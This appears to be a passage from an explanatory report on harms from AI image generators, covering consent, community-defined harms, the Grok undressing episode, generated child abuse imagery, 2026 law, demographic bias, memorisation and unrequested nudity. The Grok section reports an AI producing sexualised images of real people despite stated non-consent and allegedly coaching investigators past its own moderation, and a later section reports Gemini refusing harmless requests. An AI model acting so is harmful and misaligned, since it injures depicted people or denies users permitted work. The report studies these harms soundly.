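| Deception and forgery | A fake photograph of an arrest | The people deceived and the person shown | No, if it is done well | Usually |
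| Help with crime or dangerous acts | A picture that explains how to commit an offence | Third parties | Often | Usually |
| Stereotypes and misrepresentation | Blind people shown wearing blindfolds | The group portrayed | Sometimes; skewed shares appear only over many images | No |
| Copying of protected work | A near copy of a photographer's picture | Artists and rights holders | Only beside the original | No |
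| Exposure of private data | A memorised photograph of a patient | People in the training data | Only to someone who knows the source | No |
| Loss of work | An illustrator who loses commissions | Creative workers | No | No |

Filters on finished images are best suited to the classes with a plain "yes" or "often" in the fourth column. Identifying harms in the other classes requires information from outside the image.

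### Two pictures that a content label cannot settle

Two image files could be identical even though the person shown consented to only one of them. A realistic nude of a woman on a sofa, lit like an oil painting, could show an artist's model who agreed to the picture or the artist's former partner, who knows nothing about it.

UniSAFE's rules separate the cases on paper. They permit non-erotic nudity for art, medicine or education and prohibit non-consensual sexual content. But a classifier cannot read consent off the image. An operator could ask who the woman is, require proof of consent when a user uploads a photograph of a real person, or block all realistic nudity and lose the legitimate art along with the abuse. (For a sexual picture of a child the question does not arise, because nobody's agreement could make it acceptable.)

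Bavalatti and colleagues' review reports 9,222 prompts for "non-consensual nudity". GPT-4o mini assigned that label from the wording of each prompt, so the label is a guess unless the prompt mentions consent or the lack of it. The reviewers had too few examples to check labels at this level of detail by hand.

A generated picture of a finance minister being led out of parliament in handcuffs is satire when a comedy site captions it "What we'd all like to see". If the caption is "Arrested this morning", the same picture is a false claim about a real person, and it might move markets before anyone corrects it.

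T2ISafety would list the picture under public figures either way, because the minister is a politician. Applied strictly, that rule would also cover an ordinary portrait for a school project. UniSAFE's rules come closer, since they prohibit fabricated arrests but permit fictional scenes that carry an obvious disclaimer. However, the caption may not exist until after the model has generated the picture, and anybody can crop a disclaimer out. A stranger can then use the comedy site's picture to deceive people, even though the person who made it broke no rule.

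In both cases, the missing facts can come only from outside the model, if at all, either from the person depicted or when the picture is published. An operator would learn little from a lower unsafe rate on a content-based test about how well the model handles either picture.

### Who decides what is harmful

People can disagree about what is harmful even when they have all the facts. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) argue that detectors built around general categories such as violence and hate miss harms that particular communities recognise.

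Disability experts with long-standing research ties to people who are blind or have low vision and to people with dwarfism tested several image generators. They noted recurring problems and wrote a guideline listing six harms for each community, which two advocacy organisations then helped refine. The harms included mechanical-looking eyes and canes held the wrong way in images of blind people, and adults drawn as children or fantasy characters in images of people with dwarfism.

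Three generators then made 2,400 pictures from everyday prompts that community members had written. Existing detectors, including LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2, classified them all as safe, but the experts judged that 32.2 per cent of the pictures of blind people and 37.5 per cent of the pictures of people with dwarfism were harmful.

The detectors were not built to look for errors such as a badly drawn cane, so missing them is only weak evidence against the detectors. Xu and colleagues ran a stronger test by giving them the new guidelines. LlavaGuard still found almost nothing, and ShieldGemma 2 did worse than random guessing. Splitting the guideline into yes-or-no questions about each picture worked better. With this method, GPT-4o reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.78 for dwarfism. No method scored above 0.50 for blindness, compared with about 0.9 for good detectors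 of general harms.

The figure of roughly one picture in three depends on what counts as harm. The guidelines count factual mistakes, such as a wrongly drawn Braille device, as well as demeaning portrayals, and the study did not measure how either affects viewers. After a trial in which the experts agreed well, a single expert labelled each remaining picture. Community members wrote the prompts and validated the guidelines, but Xu and colleagues kept them out of the labelling to spare them offensive images. The paper leaves open who should have the authority to change a guideline, and therefore what a system blocks.

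Bavalatti and colleagues found that most prompts whose authors had labelled them as discrimination were classified as sexual content under the AIR scheme. They therefore want shared definitions and labelling instructions as well as a shared list of category names. Without these, results from different tests are not comparable. The Show-o model has an unsafe rate of 45.1 per cent for toxicity in T2ISafety and 60.6 per cent for plain prompts in UniSAFE, but the two tests use different prompts, categories and judges, so the gap is not evidence that the model changed.

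Common standards also reflect the priorities of the people who wrote them. The AIR scheme is based on what three governments and nine companies chose to regulate, so it would miss any harm that none of them had thought of. A shared vocabulary that leaves room for community guidelines would partly address this objection, because researchers could agree on how to define and measure a harm without agreeing that every service must block it.

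It would not settle every conflict. A fantasy illustrator may want a bearded dwarf with an axe, while the dwarfism guideline counts it as a harm to portray people with dwarfism as fantasy characters. An operator could allow this image by applying the guideline only to prompts that describe a real person or everyday life, but someone would still have to decide which prompts those are.

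## Deliberate misuse of image generators

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. Users can ask it to alter a photograph, and it posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers of people began asking it to undress women and children in photographs. Because the resulting pictures were public, outsiders could count them, which is rarely possible with images made in private.

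### The Grok case

Interest in the feature surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before this and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. Some of the women pictured were musicians or actresses, and others seemed to be ordinary X users. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Grok also added a bikini to a picture of the corpse of a woman whom an immigration agent had just killed.

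Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that a post on Grok's account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" by 3 January. The chatbot generates posts itself, so this post is poor evidence of what the company knew.

On 8 January, X limited image creation on its platform to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of pictures. About a week later, it announced that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app or website.

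NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent* reports the February findings of nine Reuters reporters who tested what the chatbot would still do. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another, with invented stories in which the person had not agreed to the edit. In mid-January, Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person.

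A second round in late January produced such pictures in 29 of 43 cases. The rate fell from 82 to 67 per cent, but with so few requests this could be chance, and Reuters could not tell whether the model or its rules had changed. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, so refusing them was feasible. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or sexual acts, so the test does not show whether Grok would have generated them.

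Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June the magazine Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual images of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Some of the images may have been old, so the finding is better evidence about the removal of pictures than about what Grok would still generate.

### The lawsuits and the company's reply

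SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon became the first American states to sue over the images. Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX over Grok’s sexual deepfakes*, notes that SpaceX had told investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action.

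Both states allege, under their consumer protection laws, that the company misled people about Grok's safety while promoting a "spicy mode" that could turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual or nude picture. The Virginia Attorney General's Office, in *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, says that the results included child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Virginia also alleges that Grok advised state investigators on how to get past its moderation, and that the January restriction to paying users let the company profit from the images without stopping them.

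The company's safety team replied in a post on X that did not directly address the lawsuits. It wrote that people who made such material had knowingly broken its rules and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026). The company says that it strengthened its protections after the misuse early in the year, and that automated software now screens every prompt and every finished image, according to Gantert's *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's 'Spicy Mode' And Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). It also says that it bans sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people who have not consented. It is also suing at least two people whom it accuses of using Grok to make CSAM.

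The Reuters test is hard to reconcile with the claim that users had to work aggressively, since the reporters asked plainly and volunteered that the person had not consented. But the test is from January and involved suggestive pictures, not explicit ones, so it cannot show how well the current safeguards work. It also does not show that the company knowingly deceived its customers, and the states' allegations remain unproven.

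More than a dozen private lawsuits raise related questions. In Britain, the MP Jess Asato is suing over sexualised images of herself. The company argues in its defence that obviously fictitious AI-generated content cannot breach anyone's right to privacy. If a court accepted that argument, a victim's privacy claim might depend on how convincing the fake was, although a picture can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake.

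### How many images Grok made

Virginia's complaint cites an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit organisation that campaigns against online abuse. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted. With the help of AI software, they classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to the figures in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The rest is multiplication:

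12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

The same calculation gave an estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children, based on 101 such images. Conger and colleagues made a separate estimate for the New York Times.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 11 days from 29 December | 9 days from 31 December |
| Images posted by Grok | About 4.6 million | About 4.4 million |
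| Images examined | Random sample of 20,000 | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women, men or children | Sexualised images of women |
| Share | 65 per cent | At least 41 per cent |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million | 1.8 million |

A sample of 20,000 is large enough to make random error small for the main figure. The usual 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0066

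or about 30,000 images in either direction. The figure for children is much less precise, because each image found in the sample stands for about 231 on X. The same kind of margin around 101 images gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

These margins assume that every image was classified correctly. If the software wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the other pictures as showing a sexualised child, it would add about 20 false cases, a fifth of the 101, unless a person removed them. Judging age from a picture is also difficult, particularly around 18.

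The definition of a sexualised image matters even more for the larger number, 3 million. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the researchers counted photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. They did not look at the prompts, so the estimate includes some pictures of invented people, and perhaps some that users requested of themselves, as well as edits of strangers' photographs. It does not show how many of the images were non-consensual.

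However, both estimates leave out anything people made privately in the Grok app. The New York Times figure, which uses a narrower count and was partly checked by hand, is the safer estimate of how many of these images were posted publicly. Even that figure is far more than a small group of abusers could plausibly have produced. Some of the harm also continued after the surge, since 29 per cent of the sampled images of children were still on X on 15 January.

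### Generated child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed, has counted AI-generated images since 2023. Its analysts confirmed 6,310 AI-generated still images as illegal in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Most of the images showed girls, and most showed children aged seven to 13.

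Video has grown faster. The Internet Watch Foundation, in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, reports 3,443 generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. About 65 per cent of the 2025 videos were in Category A, the most severe class in UK law.

The foundation cautions that the number of videos its analysts find depends partly on where they search and what the public reports to them. It also notes that several open video models came out in 2025. A change in searching alone seems unlikely to explain a rise from 13 to 3,443, but the ratio is not a reliable measure of the growth in what offenders produced.

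Generated material still appears in only a small share of reports. The foundation recorded 491 reports containing realistic AI imagery in 2025, while The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026) gives 312,030 confirmed reports of all kinds, or about 635 for each one involving AI. The share of files may differ, because a single report can cover many files and the 491 reports led to 8,029 illegal images and videos.

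Generated images often have real victims. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes how offenders can fine-tune models on photographs of real abuse to make new images of the same children. The foundation's analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the child. Girls appeared in 97 per cent of the illegal generated images they assessed in 2025.

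Children also report fakes of themselves to Report Remove, a British service that helps them keep intimate images off the internet. By October 2026, it had received 420 reports that year from children who believed somebody had faked or manipulated a picture to make it explicit, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These reports are direct evidence of harm to particular children, though many others may never come forward.

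The foundation also warns that generated material raises the risk that viewers will go on to abuse children in person. Supporting this claim would require evidence about what viewers later did, which counts of images do not provide. The foundation further warns that AI agents could help offenders build and maintain websites, but explicitly presents this as a prediction.

Its analysts describe two groups of offenders. Some spend months mastering complicated software on powerful computers, and others use a single app that requires no expertise. A safeguard in a popular app might stop many people in the second group and have no effect on the first.

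### Undressing services and altered models

Before the Grok case, people who wanted a fake nude mostly had to find a dedicated website, bot or app, known as a "nudify" service. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) puts worldwide downloads of pornographic deepfake apps in the hundreds of millions. Downloads are a poor measure of how many victims there are, since one person may never use the app and another may use it on an entire school class.

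Better figures exist for MrDeepfakes, a forum that closed in 2025. Researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego, found that it hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, an average of 11 per person. Conger and colleagues use the forum to show how unusual the scale of the Grok images was. The comparison is loose because the forum's videos were explicit, whereas the Grok images were stills and many showed people in swimwear.

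Politicians are frequent targets. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation identified fifty members of the European Parliament in connection with pornographic deepfakes, about one in 14 members. People without a public profile are exposed too. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts report that undressing services can now make sexual videos of anyone who has a picture online.

Altered models are harder to count than websites. Small files of additional weights can adapt an open-weight generator to depict one person, and the foundation warns that such files can be used to make realistic images of a specific child. Once someone has downloaded a file, the images they make with it may never pass through a service that could record or block them. The files on a sharing site would show which people users wanted to depict, but not how many images they made.

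Social networks can also make the problem harder to study. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh argues that the problem of non-consensual AI images on X extends well beyond Grok, and says that X blocked his organisation's research into them.

### Deceptive images

A fake nude can harm someone even if nobody believes it, but a fake receipt, arrest photograph or battlefield picture normally has to convince somebody before it does harm. Counting these images therefore does not measure the damage. Investigators would also need to know who saw a picture, whether they believed it and what they did next.

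Deception is also hardest to count when it succeeds. An insurer that catches 100 generated photographs of damaged cars doesn't know how many others it paid claims on. If it catches 200 the following year, fraud may have doubled or its staff may have become better at spotting it. For election fakes, the number of people who saw a picture doesn't measure its influence, because it can reach millions of voters who already held the opinion it was meant to produce.

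Sexual and political deception can overlap. In 2026, fake pictures of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie spread widely online. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* reports that she said some of her opponents had passed them off as real. This does not establish that the pictures deceived many people or cost her votes.

Bengio and colleagues describe a shortage of systematic data, so a forecast that generated pictures will swing an election or overwhelm the news needs evidence beyond the fact that convincing fakes are easy to make.

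Convincing fakes also help people cast doubt on real pictures. The Internet Watch Foundation describes a "deepfake defence", in which an offender claims that genuine evidence of abuse came from a generator and shows no real child. This defence is a clear risk to prosecutions, whether or not courts have often accepted it.

### The law in December 2026

The Take It Down Act, which became US federal law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is a photograph or a realistic fake. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not ban the tools used to make these images, and because it covers only nudity and sexually explicit conduct, many of Grok's bikini pictures probably fall outside it.

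States are trying to hold the companies that supply the tools responsible. Virginia and Oregon have taken action, and Minnesota has a law with penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use of an undressing tool. xAI sued in July to block the Minnesota law.

UK law treats realistic generated CSAM like photographs of abuse, and has a separate offence for non-photographic images such as drawings. According to The Free Press Journal, the government has also made it illegal to adapt a model to create CSAM or to distribute such a model, and developing one carries a prison sentence of up to five years. People who create sexualised images of adults without consent can face prosecution too. James Broomhall, a lawyer, told Reuters that a company could face significant fines under the Online Safety Act 2023 if it had not properly policed its tools. The Internet Watch Foundation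 says companies still have no legal duty to test their models for these risks before release.

The European Union went further by banning the systems themselves. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that since 2 December 2026 it has been illegal in the EU to sell, put into service or use an AI system that generates non-consensual intimate images or CSAM. The ban, part of the EU's AI Act, covers both services built for this purpose and general ones without adequate protections against it. Legal nudity remains allowed. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

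The definition of adequate protection will matter most for general image generators, because no filter catches everything. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, objects that the ban protects only people who are identifiable in the image, so a victim could have to prove that a picture shows her.

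The ban on CSAM generators does not make every generated image of abuse a crime throughout the EU. National criminal laws differ, and the Internet Watch Foundation says such images are still legal in some member states. A proposed directive would make producing and sharing them a crime in every member state.

On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to Agora figures in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed national regulators to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

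## Harms that need no malicious user

The EU ban and the lawsuits against SpaceX concern people who set out to harm somebody, or companies that made it easy for them. Image generators can also cause harm when the user doesn't intend any. A teacher who asks for pictures of surgeons may get twenty white men in a row, a designer may get a logo that nearly copies somebody else's, and a user may get nudity she did not ask for. All three problems begin in the training data, but they arise in different ways, and a filter that catches the nudity will miss the other two.

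### Why the pictures vary less than the world

A model trained on captioned web pictures learns which features tend to appear with which words. If four in five pictures captioned "surgeon" show a man, a model that matched those proportions would draw a man four times in five for that word.

Guidance can raise the share of men further. In a simplified case, where pictures in general show men and women equally often, guidance of strength w raises the odds of a man to a woman to the power of w. Odds of 4 to 1 become 4² = 16 to 1 when w is 2, and the share of men goes from 80 to 94 per cent. At the common default of 7.5, the rule would give odds of more than 32,000 to 1. Real generators do not follow the rule this closely, but it shows how a setting meant to make pictures match their prompts can also make them more alike.

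Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, tested how guidance strength affects bias in small models whose training data had a known skew. In one set of faces, nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. Strong guidance produced a larger share of stereotypical pictures than the training data contained, and weak guidance could produce a smaller share. In Stable Diffusion, they varied the number of denoising steps rather than guidance, which moved the share of men among pictures of lawyers between 94.9 and 98.7 per cent.

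Some apparent bias amplification comes from the way researchers test for it. Training captions are detailed, while test prompts are short and leave gender out. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) compared Stable Diffusion's pictures with its training data. According to Roos and colleagues' summary, accounting for the mismatch between captions and prompts removed much, but not all, of the amplification. Developers need to know how much bias comes from generation and how much from the training data, because better settings can reduce only the first.

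### What the early studies measured

For *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues asked three image generators for portraits of people in 146 professions. The study covers more than 96,000 pictures, and software wrote a caption for each. Among captions that mentioned a gender, women accounted for 38 per cent with Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33 per cent with version 2 and 20 per cent with DALL-E 2. Women made up 47 per cent of American workers in these professions.

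Invented people have no gender or ethnicity of their own, so the researchers also used a method that did not label individual faces. They made 2,040 pictures from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, sorted them by appearance into 24 groups, and checked which group each professional portrait most resembled. The table gives the percentage of portraits that fell into groups associated with the word "woman".

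| Professions, by women's share of the workforce | Women among US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Highest fifth | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the real share of women in professions made up mostly of men or mostly of women, but it underrepresented women in mixed professions. DALL-E 2 underrepresented women in all of these professions. The models' figures are shares of similar-looking pictures, not counts of women, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

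In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) generated 100 faces with Stable Diffusion for each of ten occupations. They used CLIP to compare each face with averages of photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender. By this measure, every generated flight attendant, nurse and housekeeper was female, and 99 per cent of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56 per cent of real software developers in the United States. CLIP has biases of its own, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate.

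Objects were skewed too, and when the prompt named no place, 99 per cent of front doors looked most like the ones the model drew for North America. Rewording the prompt did not always help, since most pictures of "a white poor person" still showed people with dark skin. OpenAI's measures to diversify DALL-E's output did produce a range of people for occupations, but Bianchi and colleagues still found stereotypes in pictures of objects and places.

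### What newer models do

Gender balance has improved in some newer models, but racial balance has improved much less. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight open models and found that all but the oldest, Stable Diffusion 1.5, were fairly balanced by sex but did poorly on racial diversity. *BAFIS* (2026), which used English and German prompts, found no more gender skew than in German employment statistics, but every model favoured white skin. The improvement in gender balance is uneven. In *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025), FLUX.1 drew men in 98 per cent of its pictures for high-income prompts and 79 per cent for low-income ones.

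Commercial systems can be just as lopsided. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 images from four phrases that specify nothing about the person, such as "a person" and "someone". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew women 93.7 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men 70.6 per cent of the time. The results from OpenAI's model depended heavily on wording. It drew men 99.2 per cent of the time for "human being" but women 72.5 per cent of the time for "someone".

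Face-analysis software classified about 96 per cent of the people in both models' pictures as white. That figure may exaggerate how alike they looked, because a separate measurement found a wider range of skin colour in Gemini's pictures, though make-up explains some of that variation.

A skew can affect how a model draws people as well as whom it draws. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, collected 51,300 faces from 27 generators using prompts that never mentioned looks. Human raters saw enough faces from 23 of the generators to allow a comparison, and rated all 23 sets more attractive than photographs of real people. Software that predicts attractiveness ratings gave the lowest scores to faces from prompts containing the words "Black", "Ethiopian" or "Nigerian".

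Such software could be biased against darker faces, so the researchers also ran it on real photographs. On one measure, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in photographs and 0.61 in generated pictures. The software's bias therefore cannot account for the whole gap in generated pictures.

They also ran a hiring experiment with 570 American adults. People who saw attractive generated faces then rated real candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy, while retouched photographs had no such effect. This is direct evidence that generated faces can change how people judge others. The researchers picked especially attractive faces, though, so an ordinary mix might have a weaker effect.

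### Google's overcorrection

Attempts to correct a skew can go wrong too. In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot included Black and Asian people in uniform when asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943. It also drew America's founding fathers as men of several races. On 22 February, Google temporarily stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google began restoring the feature that August, with a newer model and for paying users first.

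A general push for variety works for a prompt like "a surgeon", which doesn't specify what the person looks like, but not for a prompt about a particular time and place. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) found that asking for diversity affected models differently, and that some overcorrected into uniform results. Gemini's later results for "a person" suggest that Google has not found a setting that works for every prompt, although Balestrio tested it through the developer interface, where the chatbot's own adjustments may not apply.

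A content filter cannot prevent any of this, because it judges one picture at a time. Even a tally over many pictures can mislead if it combines different models. On T2ISafety's measure of imbalance, where 0 is an even split and 1 means everyone is alike, Balestrio's gender figures work out at 0.66 for Gemini and 0.13 for GPT Image. Pooling the two models' figures gives only 0.04, because their skews largely cancel out.

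### Why models copy some pictures

Training adjusts the denoiser to minimise its average squared error. At the start of generation, when the latent is almost pure noise, the prediction with the smallest error points towards the average of all the training pictures that fit the caption. For "a dog", this average is a blur of many dogs, and later steps can turn it into any of them. If only one training picture fits the caption, the prediction points towards that picture from the start.

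Most captions on the web are nearly unique, but a model has too little capacity to store every picture that goes with them. However, a picture that occurs 100 times in the training data counts 100 times in the average error, so storing it exactly reduces the error far more than storing a picture that occurs once.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) searched for copies of training images in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images as prompts and generated 500 images for each, 175 million in total. Different random starts should give different images, so when at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected a copy and compared them with the original training image.

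Under a strict limit on pixel distance, 94 images counted as copies, and inspection by eye raised the total to over a hundred. That is about one in 3,500 of the pictures tried, although these were the pictures most likely to be copied. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. About 58 per cent showed a recognisable person, and 35 per cent carried an explicit notice restricting their use.

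The researchers tested Google's Imagen on the 1,000 most duplicated pictures in its training data, and it reproduced 23. They concluded that Imagen memorised more than Stable Diffusion, but comparing the two models' rates cannot establish this, because Stable Diffusion's copies may have come mostly from its own 1,000 most duplicated pictures. A test on unusual pictures is better evidence, as Imagen reproduced three out of 500 that occurred only once in its data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none out of 10,000.

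Extraction studies generally rely on aids that ordinary users lack. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier methods depended on aids such as known captions, access to the training data or large-scale sorting of the output. But a user can also enter a memorised caption by accident. In Nasr and colleagues' study, a prompt containing only a public figure's name returned a near copy of her Wikipedia portrait.

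### What removing duplicates achieves

The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) reports that removing repeated pictures before training reduces copying, and that extraction from large models succeeds more often where duplication is higher. Removing duplicates does not stop copying altogether, since Imagen reproduced three pictures that were not repeated in its training data.

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted near copies of training images from newer systems, including Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd and Midjourney v4, with far less computation than the earlier attack. The developers of some of these systems had removed duplicates from the training data. Some of the copies were "template verbatims", his term for images that reproduce most of a training picture but vary part of it. For example, a shop might publish the same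 photograph of a sofa in forty fabrics. Software that removes duplicates could keep all forty versions, so the model would be trained on the same sofa forty times.

### Copies, styles and the courts

Nasr and colleagues counted an image as memorised only if it nearly matched a particular training picture. Stable Diffusion's portrait of Barack Obama was easy to recognise but not close to any photograph in the training data, so it did not count. The same definition excludes imitation of a painter's style. A model can learn a style from hundreds of paintings without reproducing any of them, and removing duplicates from the training data will not prevent this. A developer who wants to remove the style needs another method, such as editing the model's weights.

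Copyright generally protects particular works, not styles, so an artist whose clients switch to imitations may have no claim over the imitations themselves. But copyright can also protect characters, so a new picture of Darth Vader may infringe those rights even if it matches no existing frame. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney over such pictures in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery brought a similar case that September.

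A group of artists including Sarah Andersen sued Stability AI, Midjourney and others in US federal court in January 2023. In August 2024, a judge allowed their main copyright claims to proceed. By the end of 2025, no American court had decided whether training an image generator on copyrighted images is fair use.

European courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025, the High Court rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim, ruling that Stable Diffusion's weights do not store the photographs and so are not an infringing copy. Getty won a narrow trade mark claim over watermarks that appeared in some generated pictures, and later received permission to appeal the copyright ruling.

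A week after the London ruling, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's language models did contain copies of nine German songs, because they could reproduce the lyrics from simple prompts. That case concerned text, but the reasoning could extend to a memorised photograph.

An ordinary content filter will let a copied picture through, because a portrait or a product photograph looks harmless. To catch the copy, an operator would have to compare each new image with the training set or with a register of protected works. This comparison would find near matches but miss most imitations of style.

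### Explicit pictures that nobody asked for

The standard test for unrequested explicit or violent content is Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 prompts. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, together with a defence that steers generation away from such content. They built I2P by searching Lexica, a public collection of pictures that people had made with Stable Diffusion, for 26 keywords covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity, and collecting the prompts behind the matching pictures.

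A tool for detecting toxic language flagged only 1.5 per cent of these prompts. Schramowski and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 1.4 generate ten images per prompt, and two classifiers flagged 39 per cent of the images as inappropriate. The rate was 35 per cent for the sexual prompts and 52 per cent for the shocking ones.

The classifiers also flagged some harmless pictures, about 9 per cent by the researchers' estimate. If they missed nothing, the true rate p satisfies

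0.39 = p + 0.09 (1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.33, or about a third of the images.

This rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts whose pictures already matched words for unpleasant things, and some of the people who wrote those prompts probably wanted such pictures. A prompt can describe a gruesome scene in polite language and still score low for toxicity. I2P therefore shows that mild wording can lead to explicit pictures, but not how often those pictures surprise the user.

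In another experiment in the same paper, Schramowski and colleagues prompted the model with the names of 50 countries or nationalities, each followed by the word "body", and made 100 images for each. On average, 35 per cent of the images showed explicit nudity, but for Japan over 75 per cent did. Of the 100 training pictures closest to "japanese body", 90 per cent were explicit, compared with an average of 22 per cent across the 50 countries. The stereotype and the unwanted nudity both come from the web pictures associated with "japanese body", which are mostly pornographic.

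Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual material out of the training data, showed less of this bias but still some. There is little evidence about more recent models. UniSAFE covers GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, but it starts from descriptions of harmful pictures, so its unsafe rates measure how systems handle harmful requests rather than what they add to innocent ones.

A filter on finished images helps more here than with stereotypes or copies, since nudity and gore are visible in the picture whatever the user typed. A prompt filter that looks for offensive words would let through nearly all the prompts in I2P. The image filter only helps if it is switched on. In 2022, Lexica's own generator returned pictures that Stable Diffusion's filter would have withheld.

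## Filtering the training data

Developers filter training data before the model exists, so whoever runs the model later cannot switch this safeguard off. They define the concept they want to keep out, search the pictures and captions for it, delete every match, and train the model on what is left.

Filtering the training data does not change a model that has already been trained. A developer who discovers a problem after training has to train the model again. *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) puts the training time for Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 150,000 hours on A100 processors.

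### Why deleting the forbidden pictures is not enough

Removing CSAM from a dataset does not stop a model from generating new CSAM, because the model can combine what it learns separately from ordinary photographs of children and from adult pornography.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied this ability with simple pictures of a circle or a triangle, in red or blue, large or small, which gives eight combinations. They trained small diffusion models on some of the eight and tested whether the models could generate the others. A model trained on large red circles, large red triangles and large blue circles could learn to draw a large blue triangle. Combinations that differed from the training pictures in two properties took longer to learn than those that differed in one.

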